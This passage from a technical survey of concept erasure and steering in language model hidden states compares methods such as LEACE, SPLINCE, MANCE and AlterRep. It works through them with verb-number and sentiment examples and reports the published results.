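To find out what a given non-concept part h⊥ contributes, they add many different concept parts to it, one at a time, apply the softmax to each sum and average the resulting probabilities. To find out what a concept part h∥ contributes, they hold it fixed and average over the non-concept parts. They then calculate the mutual information from these averages. They call it counterfactual mutual information, I_q, because many of the combined states would never occur in the model.

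If the model in the example reads lemma and number from separate coordinates, random pairing produces these frequencies:

| | walks | walk | goes | go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | 0.21 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| plural | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.21 |

Both verbs are now singular 70% of the time, so the lemma no longer gives any information about the number. All 0.88 bits lie on the number axis, and removing it counts as a complete success.

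The diagonal line joining the two original states scores as well as the number axis, because removing the diagonal makes the states identical. Yet moving a state along the diagonal turns "walk" into "goes" instead of "walks". Random pairing keeps the measure from penalising the number axis, but it can't identify that axis when number and lemma always change together in the examples.

### Four criteria

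Guerner and colleagues define four criteria and express each as a ratio, where higher is better. H∥ is the concept part of the hidden state, and H⊥ is the non-concept part.

| Criterion | Ratio | What a low value means for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H) | The rest of the state still favours the old value, and an edit has to overcome it. |
| Encapsulation | I_q(C; H∥) / I(C; H) | The concept part has little control over the concept, so setting it often won't be enough. |
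| Containment | 1 − I_q(X; H∥ given C) / I(X; H given C) | Changing the concept part also changes which word comes next, beyond its number. |
| Stability | I_q(X; H⊥ given C) / I(X; H given C) | The non-concept part has lost other information about the next word, so the new word may not fit the text. |

The less extreme data from the previous section show how the criteria work together. There, "go" is singular 80% of the time and "walk" 20%. With the word vectors of the four-word example, each hidden state gives its own number a probability of 88%. The ratios for two candidate directions are:

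| Direction removed | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number axis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Mean difference δ | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

δ scores nearly perfectly on erasure and encapsulation. Its tilt towards the lemma becomes obvious only in the containment and stability scores, because moving along δ changes the verb as well as its number, and removing δ destroys most of the information about which verb should come next. Without random pairing, even the true number axis would get an erasure score of only 0.67, because the lemma would still predict number.

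The stability of 1.20 is correct. In the original data, grammatical number partly predicts the lemma, so the hidden state can add only 0.725 bits about the verb. After random pairing, number no longer predicts the lemma, so the lemma coordinate adds 0.87 bits. Dividing 0.87 by 0.725 gives 1.20.

Part of a vector can never hold more information than the whole, but this limit applies only when both are measured the same way. Guerner and colleagues divide a quantity measured on randomly paired states by one measured on ordinary states. They expected the ratios to fall between 0 and 1, but the definitions do not guarantee this. Stability could therefore come out at 1.00 despite a small loss, if the different denominator happens to cancel it. Dividing by the total for randomly paired states, I_q(X; H | C), would keep stability at or below 1.

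### Results for verb number and restaurant reviews

Guerner and colleagues applied the criteria to one-dimensional subspaces estimated with LEACE. Besides verb number, they studied opinions in restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a benchmark by Abraham and colleagues (2022) that labels each review as positive or negative about the ambiance, food, noise and service. They added a short prompt, such as "The food was", to the end of each review so that the next word would probably be a positive or negative adjective. They introduced the prompts after erasure had worked poorly on the last hidden state of the review alone.

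| Concept | Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number | Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Ambiance | GPT-2 large | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Ambiance | Llama 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Food | GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Food | Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
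| Noise | GPT-2 large | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Noise | Llama 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Service | GPT-2 large | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For verb number, the two models give similar results. One direction out of more than a thousand holds about half of the information about number, and the rest of the state holds a little under a quarter. Stability is about 1, so removing the direction does little measurable damage to the choice of verb. These results are good evidence for a number direction that is mostly separate from other information, but they fall well short of supporting the hypothesis that all the information about number lies in the subspace.

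The two shares add up to only 74% for GPT-2 large and 78% for Llama 2. A plausible reason is that in ordinary text both parts favour the same grammatical number and so reinforce each other. Random pairing often combines a singular concept part with a remainder that favours the plural, which makes the choice less certain.

Ambiance in GPT-2 large has the highest erasure in the table but by far the lowest encapsulation, so quoting erasure alone would be misleading. The non-concept part holds 16% of the information about sentiment and the concept part 9%, so the remaining three quarters disappears when the parts come from different reviews. Setting this direction to "positive" would give little control over the next adjective. Food in Llama 2 is the most promising of the review concepts, with an encapsulation of 0.97, although the rest of the state also has some influence.

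The review concepts are probably harder for reasons that have little to do with the geometry of hidden states. "Walks" and "walk" differ only in number, but the sentiment words don't come in such pairs. ChatGPT supplied the word lists, and in the one for noise, "lively" and "quiet" are both positive, while "silent" and "loud" are both negative. A single direction is unlikely to separate these groups cleanly. The hidden states also hold less information about sentiment (0.21 to 0.41) than about verb number (about 0.50 on the same scale), so an error of a given size changes the ratios more.

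Ordinary mutual information, without random pairing, usually gives worse results for the reviews. For food in GPT-2 large, the erasure score is 0.27 instead of 0.74. Guerner and colleagues conclude that LEACE found the concept direction more accurately than a correlational analysis suggests, while correlated clues remained in the rest of the state. They also take the imperfect containment scores as a sign that the concepts are strongly correlated with other features. But random pairing has already separated the two parts, so a more likely immediate cause is that the estimated direction is tilted, like δ in the invented data, and favours some words over others with the same number or sentiment.

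High erasure may also occur because concept parts taken from real texts outweigh a weaker signal in the remainder. Suppose that the concept part shifts the log odds of a singular verb by 10 in either direction, while the remainder shifts them by 3. If singular and plural concept parts are equally common, the average probability of a singular verb is about 50% whatever the remainder is, and erasure comes out at 1.00. But projecting the concept part away entirely leaves log odds of 3 or −3, so either the singular or the plural verb is still 95% likely. This remaining signal matters a great deal if the goal is for the model to have no preference, though it hardly matters when number is overwritten with a strong value.

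These measurements also depend on choices unrelated to the subspace. In an earlier draft, Guerner and colleagues also used LEACE to estimate the direction in GPT-2 large, but they counted only single-token verbs. They put a verb such as "disambiguates", which the model splits in two, in the category of words without number. Erasure for verb number was about one half in that draft and 0.78 in the later version, which includes multi-token verbs. The change in the word list may not explain the whole difference, but a gap this large makes it unwise to compare ratios across studies that define the concept differently.

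### Why nobody has optimised the measure

Guerner and colleagues didn't search for the subspace that scores best on these criteria, because the calculation involves nested averages. Scoring a single candidate direction takes an average over all non-concept parts, and each term of that average needs another average over all concept parts. In principle, both averages run over an infinite set, since every possible text has its own hidden state. Even with 1,000 sampled states, there are a million combinations, each with a softmax over the whole vocabulary. A search would have to repeat the calculation for every small change in the direction.

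Guerner and colleagues therefore used LEACE, which has a different objective, and left a workable approximation to future research, so the scores are a lower limit on what one direction can achieve. When erasure stops at 0.78, correlated clues may have led LEACE to a worse direction, or part of the information about number may not be linear at all. They say their experiments can't distinguish these two explanations. A better search could fix only the first problem.

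### Measuring an edit with separate probes

Probe-based measures avoid these nested averages and work at any layer. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues train "validation probes" on examples not used to design the edit, then apply them before and after the edit. One probe predicts the property the edit targets, and another predicts a property the edit should not change.

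Completeness measures how close the target probe's output comes to the intended result. When an edit should turn singular into plural, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to "plural" after the edit. When an edit should remove number, the ideal output is 50% for each of the two values. If the probe still gives one value 90%, completeness is 0.2, and if it gives one value 100%, completeness is 0.

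Selectivity measures how little the other probe's output changes, relative to the largest change possible. Suppose this probe gives "plural" a probability of 80% before the edit and 60% afterwards. The probability changes by 20 points out of a possible 80, so selectivity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Reliability is again the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

The experiments used BERT and Wikipedia sentences with the verb masked out, similar to "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", without changing that of the noun just before the gap, "keys". The two numbers are correlated in ordinary text, so Canby and colleagues balanced the training data for the validation probes so that neither probe would rely on the other's property. They left the correlation in the data for the edits to make the test more realistic. In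 the final layer, the probes identified the subject's number with 99.4% accuracy and the other noun's with 88.4%.

The table gives the final-layer scores at each method's most reliable setting.

| Method | What the edit does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, sets a new value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | non-linear, sets a new value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
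| AutoAttack | non-linear, sets a new value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | non-linear, sets a new value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removes the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | linear, removes the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep comes from the relative-clause study by Ravfogel and colleagues. It uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but moves the hidden state to the opposite side of each classifier's boundary instead of deleting the directions the classifiers find. The non-linear methods, which come from research on fooling image classifiers, train a non-linear probe and make small changes to the coordinates until the probe produces the desired output.

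In these results, the advantage of non-linear edits mentioned in the previous section depends on the layer. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that task-relevant information may become more linear towards the output, where the model chooses a word by dot products. If so, good scores for a linear subspace at the final hidden state, such as those for verb number in GPT-2 large, don't justify the same edit in the middle of the model.

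The contrast between INLP and AlterRep is harder to interpret. They use the same classifiers, yet completeness is 0.33 for INLP and 1.00 for AlterRep. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no sentence whose subject is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were therefore never trained on a state without number, and their confident predictions about such states may reflect unfamiliar input instead of leftover information. Using the same probes for every method doesn't remove this problem, because only the removal methods produce such states. The table therefore doesn't show that INLP leaves two thirds of the information about number in BERT.

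The low scores also don't contradict the guarantee of LEACE, which Canby and colleagues didn't test. That guarantee covers new linear probes trained on the edited states, whereas completeness is measured with an existing probe, which may rely on directions that the edit didn't touch. Canby and colleagues consider an existing probe more relevant for studying a trained model, because the model's later layers also stay fixed after the edit. But the probe is only a stand-in for those layers. An edit can change the probe's output while the model uses another direction for grammatical number, or change the model's choice without affecting the probe's output. Canby and colleagues address part of this worry by passing the edited final-layer states to BERT's output layer. This test produced the result mentioned earlier, that reliable edits affect the model's behaviour more strongly.

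Selectivity scores cover fewer properties than containment and stability. A selectivity of 0.72 refers only to the grammatical number of one other noun, so an edit could change the tense, the verb or the topic without lowering it. Containment and stability cover the whole choice of the next word, and they don't require a list of the properties at risk. But they don't identify which property changed, and they miss damage that appears only in later words. In BERT, for instance, a probe can detect that an edit has changed the grammatical number of "keys" even if the change doesn't affect the masked verb.

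*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) measures completeness, selectivity and reliability on Llama 3 8B and the small model Pythia 70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, and higher reliability than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on all but one of the grammatical tasks. The exception was the number of reflexive pronouns such as "themselves", where FGSM was more selective. Among methods with a completeness of 1.00, reliability differs only because selectivity does, so the ranking of the best methods depends heavily on which other properties the experimenters probe.

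## Removing the concept from the hidden state

To erase a concept, researchers keep the non-concept part of a hidden state and give every text the same concept part:

h′ = Ph + cv.

Setting c = 0 gives the plain projection. LEACE instead preserves the average hidden state, which for an orthogonal projection means setting c to the average of v · h. Changing c shifts every edited state by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a probe trained on those states, but it does affect the model's next-word predictions because the word vectors stay fixed.

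In the four-word example, suppose singular texts have a number coordinate of 1.5, plural texts have −1.5, and 80% of the texts are singular. The average coordinate is then 0.9. A third option is to draw concept parts at random from other texts and average the resulting probabilities. Guerner and colleagues use this method to test a model after erasure.

| Concept part after erasure | Probability of "walks" rather than "walk", in every text |
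|---|---|
| Zero | 50% |
| The average, 0.9 | 86% |
| Random draws from other texts | 77% |

In all three cases the text no longer affects the choice, but only the first edit leaves the model undecided. The other two leave it with a standing preference for the commoner form. For a fixed constant c, the log odds of "walks" against "walk" after erasure are

(e_walks − e_walk) · Ph + c (e_walks − e_walk) · v.

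The first term contains any clues to number that remain in the rest of the state, and the second is the same for every text. After erasure, the model's prediction depends on these two terms, and the constant can easily outweigh the clues.

### English verbs after erasure

Guerner and colleagues found such a preference in GPT-2 large. In the 2023 version of their study, which used R-LACE, the unedited model chose the right form for over 90% of plural verbs. After they erased one direction, its accuracy on them fell to nearly zero, because it almost always gave the singular form the higher probability. The plural was the rarer class in their training data. In the French model, erasure lowered accuracy on the feminine, also the rarer class, though the pattern was less clear. Guerner and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the quality and amount of data they were trained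 on.

A single accuracy figure can understate the effect of removing the concept. If 80% of the test verbs were singular, a model that always chose the singular would still score 80%. Separate accuracies for singular and plural verbs are more informative. If the model's choice no longer depends on the subject's number, it picks the singular equally often in singular and plural texts, so the two accuracies must add up to 100%.

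Even zero accuracy on plurals doesn't show that erasure removed all the information about number. Suppose the constant favours the singular by log odds of 1.8, and leftover clues add 1 in singular texts and subtract 1 in plural texts. "Walks" then gets a probability of 94% in singular texts and 69% in plural ones. It is chosen every time, so accuracy on plurals is zero, but the two kinds of text remain easy to tell apart by their probabilities. This probably happened in GPT-2 large, since the same version of the study found that erasure removed only about half of the information about number.

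The edit also has to come at the point where the model chooses between the two verb forms. If a model splits "disambiguates" into "disambiguate" and "s", both forms begin with the same token, and the model chooses between them only at the next one. The later version of the study edits only the hidden state for the first token, so erasure can't affect the choice for such a pair. Tests that include many such verbs will underestimate the edit's effect.

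### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) made erasure a common way to study language models with *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from BERT's representations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If part of speech matters for prediction, for instance, removing it should make the predictions worse. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how important that property was for the task, so probe accuracy reveals little about which properties BERT relies on.

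However, accuracy can fall for other reasons. The edit may remove so many directions that accuracy would fall whichever ones were chosen. Deleting the same number of random directions measures this effect, but it can't detect damage to information correlated with the concept. In the *LEACE* experiment on LLaMA 7B, removing random subspaces did no measurable harm, yet two methods of removing part of speech gave losses 1.5 bits apart. Either method would have easily passed the random control, and the one with the higher loss would have made part of speech look far more important.

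Elazar and colleagues also retrained the model after erasure while supplying the correct value of the property, reasoning that if performance fully recovered, the edit had removed nothing else. Guerner and colleagues doubt this test because performance rose with the extra training, which suggests that the training improves the model in general. They also object that amnesic probing scores word prediction without identifying which words compete at each step. Deleting grammatical number might reverse every choice between "walk" and "walks" but hardly affect overall accuracy, since most words are not verbs.

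Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer re-examined amnesic probing in 2025 and found that INLP, the removal method it originally used, makes random changes to the states. Some of the measured damage therefore came from INLP itself, which weakens claims about how much BERT depends on any particular property. It is still easy, however, to find information that a model doesn't use, so the general lesson holds.

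### Where BERT uses number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues used a task that a model can't solve without information about grammatical number. Each text has a right and a wrong verb form, and they measured how erasing this information changed the relative probabilities of the two. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number to choose the verb, that it encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, and that it passes the information from a noun to its verb in identifiable layers.

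A null result after erasure is therefore hard to interpret. The experimenter may have picked the wrong position, since deleting grammatical number at the noun should have little effect once the information has reached the verb. They may also have used the wrong direction, such as one estimated from nouns but applied to verbs. In either case, BERT's predictions could stay the same even if it depends heavily on number.

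### Why a linear erasure leaves traces

After an edit in the middle of the model, attention can bring the concept back from an unedited position. For example, if someone removes grammatical number at the last word of "The kids often", the next layer can still read it from "kids". The transfer that Lasri and colleagues found makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that BERT restores number after an erasure. One remedy is to erase the concept at every layer, as *LEACE* did with part of speech. No layers follow the final hidden state, so the model can't restore a concept erased there.

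The other weakness is that equal class means don't make two classes identical. In the invented data, a curved rule could still recover grammatical number after LEACE, because the cube of the coordinate that LEACE leaves averages 0.77 for the singular and −0.77 for the plural. Both classes already have a variance of 0.64, so equalising the variances as well would not help.

These traces are large in real models. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE halfway through the layers of 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. They removed three concepts: the gender of the person in a biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They then trained a small non-linear probe on the edited states. Its accuracy was on average about 19 percentage points above the baseline of always guessing the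 most common answer. The gap varied a lot between concepts. For sycophancy, a slightly extended linear erasure reduced the probe's accuracy to 56.3%, against a baseline of 56.0%, so almost nothing remained. For gender, the same edit left the probe 14.8 points above the baseline.

How much such a trace matters depends on the layer. The model scores each word by taking the dot product of its word vector with the final hidden state, so after LEACE is applied to that state, the log odds between any two words have the same average over singular texts as over plural ones. If LEACE is applied in the middle of the model, the hidden state still passes through non-linear feed-forward blocks. A block that computed something like the cube in the example would turn the curved trace back into a linear one, and every later layer could use the concept again.

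### SPLINCE: protecting a chosen property

LEACE keeps the average change to the states small, but a small change can still fall on something important. SPLINCE lets the experimenter name a second property that the edit must leave alone. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, first published it under the name SPLICE. Write Σ_xz for the covariance between the states and the concept, and Σ_xy for the covariance between the states and the protected property. Among all matrices P that satisfy

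PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy,

SPLINCE chooses the edit that moves the states least on average among those that meet both conditions. When the concept and the protected property each have two values, the first condition makes the concept's class means equal, as LEACE does. The second leaves the direction and size of the difference between the protected property's class means unchanged. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that preserving only the size would generally be a weaker requirement.

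The solution is another oblique projection:

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW.

As in LEACE, W whitens the states and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The columns of U span the whitened directions at right angles to those that covary with the concept. The columns of V span the directions that covary with the protected property and those that covary with neither. The middle of the formula moves each whitened state along the concept's directions into the space spanned by V. If the concept and the protected property covary with directions that are at right angles after whitening, the result is the same as LEACE. If they covary with the same direction, no solution exists, because the edit would have to both delete and keep that direction. This happens in Guerner's extreme table, where lemma and number always change together.

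Holstege and colleagues also prove that the difference between LEACE and SPLINCE disappears if someone trains a new linear classifier on the edited states without a penalty on large weights. Any two projections that send the same directions to zero then lead to the same predictions, because the classifier can adjust to where the states have landed. A language model's word vectors can't adjust, so its choice of next word depends on where the states land as well as on which direction the edit deletes.

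The invented data below show how much can depend on it. Three of the edits delete the same direction δ, and a retrained classifier would treat them alike. Each cell gives the probability of a verb's singular form against its plural form, using the word vectors from the four-word example. The protected property in the last row is the lemma.

| Edit | "walks" texts (10%) | "walk" texts (40%) | "goes" texts (40%) | "go" texts (10%) | Right choices |
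|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 100% |
| δ removed orthogonally | 80% | 59% | 41% | 20% | 20% |
| LEACE | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| SPLINCE | 5% | 32% | 68% | 95% | 80% |

Orthogonal removal makes the model wrong most of the time, while LEACE leaves it with no preference. SPLINCE keeps the average "walk" state in place, and that average leans towards the plural because "walk" is usually plural in these data. The model therefore gives each verb its usual number and is right in 80% of the texts, even though the class means are equal. A real hidden state has many more dimensions, which gives SPLINCE more room, but the example shows that protecting a property correlated with the concept can preserve the concept's influence on the output.

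Holstege and colleagues tested their method on next-word prediction. One data set has prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", each with two scores for the profession. The stereotype score is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse". The factual score is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress", where gender is part of the word's meaning. They aimed to remove the stereotype's influence on the model's choice between "he" and "she" while keeping the influence of factual gender. The table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a score rises by one, so 1 means no influence.

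| Model | Edit of the last layer | Stereotype factor | Factual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | none | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.32 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.81 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods remove most of the influence of stereotypes but overshoot slightly. The factor is now below 1, so a stereotypically male profession makes "he" a little less likely. SPLINCE keeps far more of the factual influence than LEACE in all three models, but the factor for that influence still grows by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and falls by almost a third in Llama 3. SPLINCE preserves a covariance in the hidden states, which evidently doesn't keep the odds of "he" and "she" constant.

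A second test used WinoBias, a set of prompts in which the model must decide which of two professions a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of the three models, especially when the right answer went against the stereotype. Both tests score only the next word, so they don't measure how the edits affect longer texts. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should beat LEACE. SPLINCE also protects only the information that the experimenter specifies.

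### MANCE: staying close to natural states

MANCE tries to protect properties that nobody has named. Avitan and colleagues start from the assumption that the hidden states of ordinary texts don't fill the whole space but lie near a curved region with fewer dimensions, a manifold. Their hypothesis is that an edit which stays close to this region will do less harm to other information than an equally effective edit in any direction. The method handles non-linear traces as well, because a non-linear probe guides it. Each round works as follows:

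1. For every state, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited states and the main directions in which these neighbours vary.
2. Compute the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest.
3. Keep only the part of that direction that lies along the neighbours' directions, with more weight on those in which they vary most.
4. Move the state a short way along the result.

With û for the final direction, scaled to length one, the move is

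x′ = x − λ(x · û)û.

With λ = 1, this would delete the component along û. But the method chooses λ separately for each state, so that the move covers at most a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. Across the language models λ averaged about 29, which pushes the component well past zero. Each round is therefore better understood as a small step than as a projection. The procedure runs for 60 rounds and trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious trace of the concept can expose another. In principle, the steps can add up to six times the average distance to the neighbours.

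Two variants, MANCE+ and MANCE++, start with a quick linear edit. MANCE+ applies LEACE, while MANCE++ applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the variances of the classes differ most. Avitan and colleagues trained a new non-linear probe to measure how much of the concept remained. They measured damage by how much accuracy another probe lost on a related property, such as profession when the target was gender. The table shows how far the first probe's accuracy remained above that of guessing the majority class when the second probe lost at most 1 or 5 percentage points. Brackets show how many of the 39 cases were within each limit.

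| Method | Remaining, loss up to 1 point | Remaining, loss up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

The third row tests the hypothesis most directly. Its method uses the same preparation, the same kind of probe and steps of similar average size, but lets the states move in any direction. It meets the strict limit in only 20 cases and leaves more of the concept in those, so the constraint seems to help. Another non-linear method, Obliviator, is harder to assess. Avitan and colleagues give it 4.3 points in all 39 cases in one comparison, but in another they count only 13 cases within the strict limit, with no remaining information in those.

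Gender was the hardest concept to remove because it is strongly correlated with profession. MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in 3 of the 13 models under the strict limit and in 12 under the looser one. Even with the best of these methods, completely removing a correlated concept still has side effects.

The exact zeros are weaker evidence than the gap to LEACE. For methods that work in rounds, Avitan and colleagues picked the round with the least remaining information on the same 2,400 test examples they used for the final score. With so few examples, accuracy varies by about a point by chance, so choosing the best of many rounds makes the result look better than it is. INLP had the same advantage but still left almost 14 points. A larger probe might also recover more than the small one used for scoring.

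MANCE is also slower than LEACE. In one timed case, it took about eight minutes on a powerful graphics processor, while LEACE took under four seconds. MANCE must also search for neighbours again for each new state, which would seriously slow a model that generates text one token at a time.

All these results come from probes. Avitan and colleagues did not put the edited states back into the models to see which words came out, and they did not study grammatical number. Keeping edited states close to natural ones ought to help with predicting the next word, because the later layers learned from natural states. For number, however, this may conflict with removing the concept. An English present-tense verb needs a singular or plural subject, so a state that encodes no number may not be close to any natural state.

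## Setting the concept to a chosen value

Erasure gives every text the same concept part. To steer a model, an experimenter has to give the state a concept part with the wanted value, for example one that makes the model write "walks" after "The kids". For a single direction v, the edited state still has the form

h′ = Ph + cv,

but c now depends on the request. Published methods differ mainly in how they arrive at c. The choice matters because the word vectors stay fixed. If c is too small, the old verb form stays ahead, and if it is too large, other words may change as well.

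### Mirroring a state across the probes' boundaries

AlterRep, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, computes the new concept part from the old one. It starts from the probes that INLP trains, which are at right angles to one another. Each probe divides the space into two halves with a plane, and AlterRep moves the state to the wanted side of every plane. If w₁ to w_m are the probes' directions, each of length one, the edits towards the positive and the negative value are

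h⁺ = Ph + α Σᵢ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ,

h⁻ = Ph − α Σᵢ |wᵢ · h| wᵢ.

With a strength α of 1, a state on the wrong side of a plane moves to its mirror image, and a state on the right side stays where it is. A larger α moves both further from the plane. After the edit, all m probes give the wanted answer. Their directions are at right angles, so only the term α|wᵢ · h|, with the sign the experimenter chose, affects probe i.

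This guarantee covers the probes but not the model's choice of word. A state that hardly favoured either form before the edit favours the requested one only weakly afterwards. In the four-word example, the number coordinate for "The kids" is −1.5, and its mirror image, 1.5, gives "walks" a probability of 93.5%. But a text with a coordinate of −0.1 would end up at 0.1, where "walks" leads "walk" by only 55 to 45. Even with α = 4, the lead would be only 69 to 31.

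Ravfogel and colleagues used AlterRep to test whether BERT relies on the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", the verb "is" stands outside the clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If an edit makes BERT treat the verb as part of the clause, BERT should prefer "are", which agrees with "officers". Because the edit changes how BERT represents the verb's position relative to the clause, while the test measures grammatical number, it is harder for the edit to succeed by simply favouring one verb form.

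They put every verb in the training sentences in the past tense to keep grammatical number out of the subspace, since most English verbs have the same past-tense form for singular and plural. They generated 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause. They trained the probes to distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside one. The outside words included the same words in sentences without a relative clause, such as "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". The resulting subspace had eight dimensions, and α was 4. They masked the verb, edited the state at its position in one layer and ran the remaining layers as usual.

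In sentences whose two nouns differed in number, the base version of BERT had an error probability of 8% before any edit. The edit towards "inside the clause" raised it when made at layers 5 to 8 of 12, and the largest increase was 14 percentage points, at layer 7. Even then, BERT on average still gave the right verb most of the probability. The edit towards "outside the clause" lowered the error probability by at most 2 points, at layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. However, BERT already made few mistakes, so there was little to correct. On the sentences it had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the error probability by up to 16 points and at best reversed the model's preference in about 30% of cases.

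The controls are good evidence that the edit changed information about clauses. Editing ten random eight-dimensional subspaces produced only small changes that didn't follow the predicted pattern. The real edit had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause or with two nouns of the same number, except at a strength of 8 and, to a lesser degree, 6, perhaps because those edited states were too unlike the ones BERT normally produces. A subspace learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent them partly in the same way.

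A larger BERT with 24 layers responded to edits in layers 12 to 17. The evidence from smaller versions is weaker because editing random subspaces changed their predictions more, and the two-layer version showed no effect beyond that of random subspaces. Ravfogel and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from layers where edits had no effect, because the later layers are non-linear and may transform an edited state in ways that a linear analysis misses.

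### Borrowing concept parts from other texts

Guerner and colleagues take the new concept part from texts that already have the wanted value, so its size doesn't depend on the state they edit. To request a singular verb after "The kids", they

1. keep Ph, the non-concept part of the current state;
2. choose another text that calls for a singular verb, and take the concept part of its hidden state g;
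3. add the two parts and apply the softmax;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 with many texts and average the word probabilities.

In symbols, the probability of the word x is

p(x | Ph, do(C = c)) = Σ_g p(x | Ph + (I − P)g) p(g | c),

where C is the concept and c the requested value. They call the edit a do-intervention. The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality, where do(C = c) means that someone sets C to c from outside instead of merely observing that it has this value.

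The averaging comes after the softmax, and the order affects the result. Suppose two singular texts have number coordinates of 0.5 and 2.5. In the four-word example, these coordinates give "walks" probabilities of 71.8% and 97.5%, which average 84.7%. Averaging the coordinates first gives 1.5, which makes the probability of "walks" 93.5%. The softmax flattens out near 100%, so going from 1.5 up to 2.5 raises the probability less than going down to 0.5 lowers it.

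The two procedures can favour different words. If the borrowed coordinates are 1, 1 and −3, their mean is slightly negative, and inserting this mean gives "walks" only 34% of the probability that it shares with "walk". Averaging the probabilities gives "walks" 59%, because an extreme text can't lower its own probability below zero. Inserting the mean concept part of the singular texts is therefore a different edit from the do-intervention.

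With a one-dimensional subspace, little extra computation is needed. The experimenter computes e_w · Ph and e_w · v once for every word. For each borrowed text, the experimenter then only has to add a new multiple of e_w · v to e_w · Ph and apply a softmax.

### The causal graph behind the do-intervention

The formula depends on an assumption about how a model could use a concept. Guerner and colleagues draw this assumption as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. In the usual description of a language model, the text determines the hidden state, which determines the probabilities of the next word. Their graph adds the concept as a separate cause. The text makes some values of C more likely than others, and the model selects one value before it selects a word. That value sets the concept part of the hidden state, while the text sets the non-concept part.

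Because the text influences both parts, they are correlated. For example, "The kids" makes a plural verb likely and also suggests verbs for things children do. A do-intervention removes the arrow from the text to C but leaves the arrow to the non-concept part. The formula can therefore combine the non-concept part of one text with the concept parts of others.

Guerner and colleagues contrast this with a method by Yang and Klein (2021), which does not change the hidden state. Yang and Klein train a classifier to predict the concept and use Bayes' rule to adjust the word probabilities towards the chosen value. In the graph for that method, no arrow leads from the concept C to the word, so setting C from outside would not affect the word. The method instead conditions on the value of C.

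A transformer computes the same hidden state every time it reads the same text, and the only random step is sampling a word from the final probabilities. It has no separate step that selects a value for the concept. After "The sheep", for example, the verb may be singular or plural. In the graph, the model would first select one of the two, and its hidden state would depend on that selection, whereas a real model has a single hidden state that leaves both forms possible.

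Guerner and colleagues consider this a minor departure from reality. It makes little difference for "The kids", which is clearly plural. It matters more for the texts whose concept parts are averaged. "The sheep" can count as singular because a singular verb happened to follow it, even if its hidden state barely favours the singular. Including such texts would weaken the average.

They also prove that if the graph is correct, a subspace meets all four of their criteria perfectly under the intervention. But the proof assumes that each value has exactly one concept part, which would make averaging over many texts unnecessary. The measured direction for verb number holds only about half of the information about number, so the graph describes it only approximately.

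### Requesting singular and plural verbs in English

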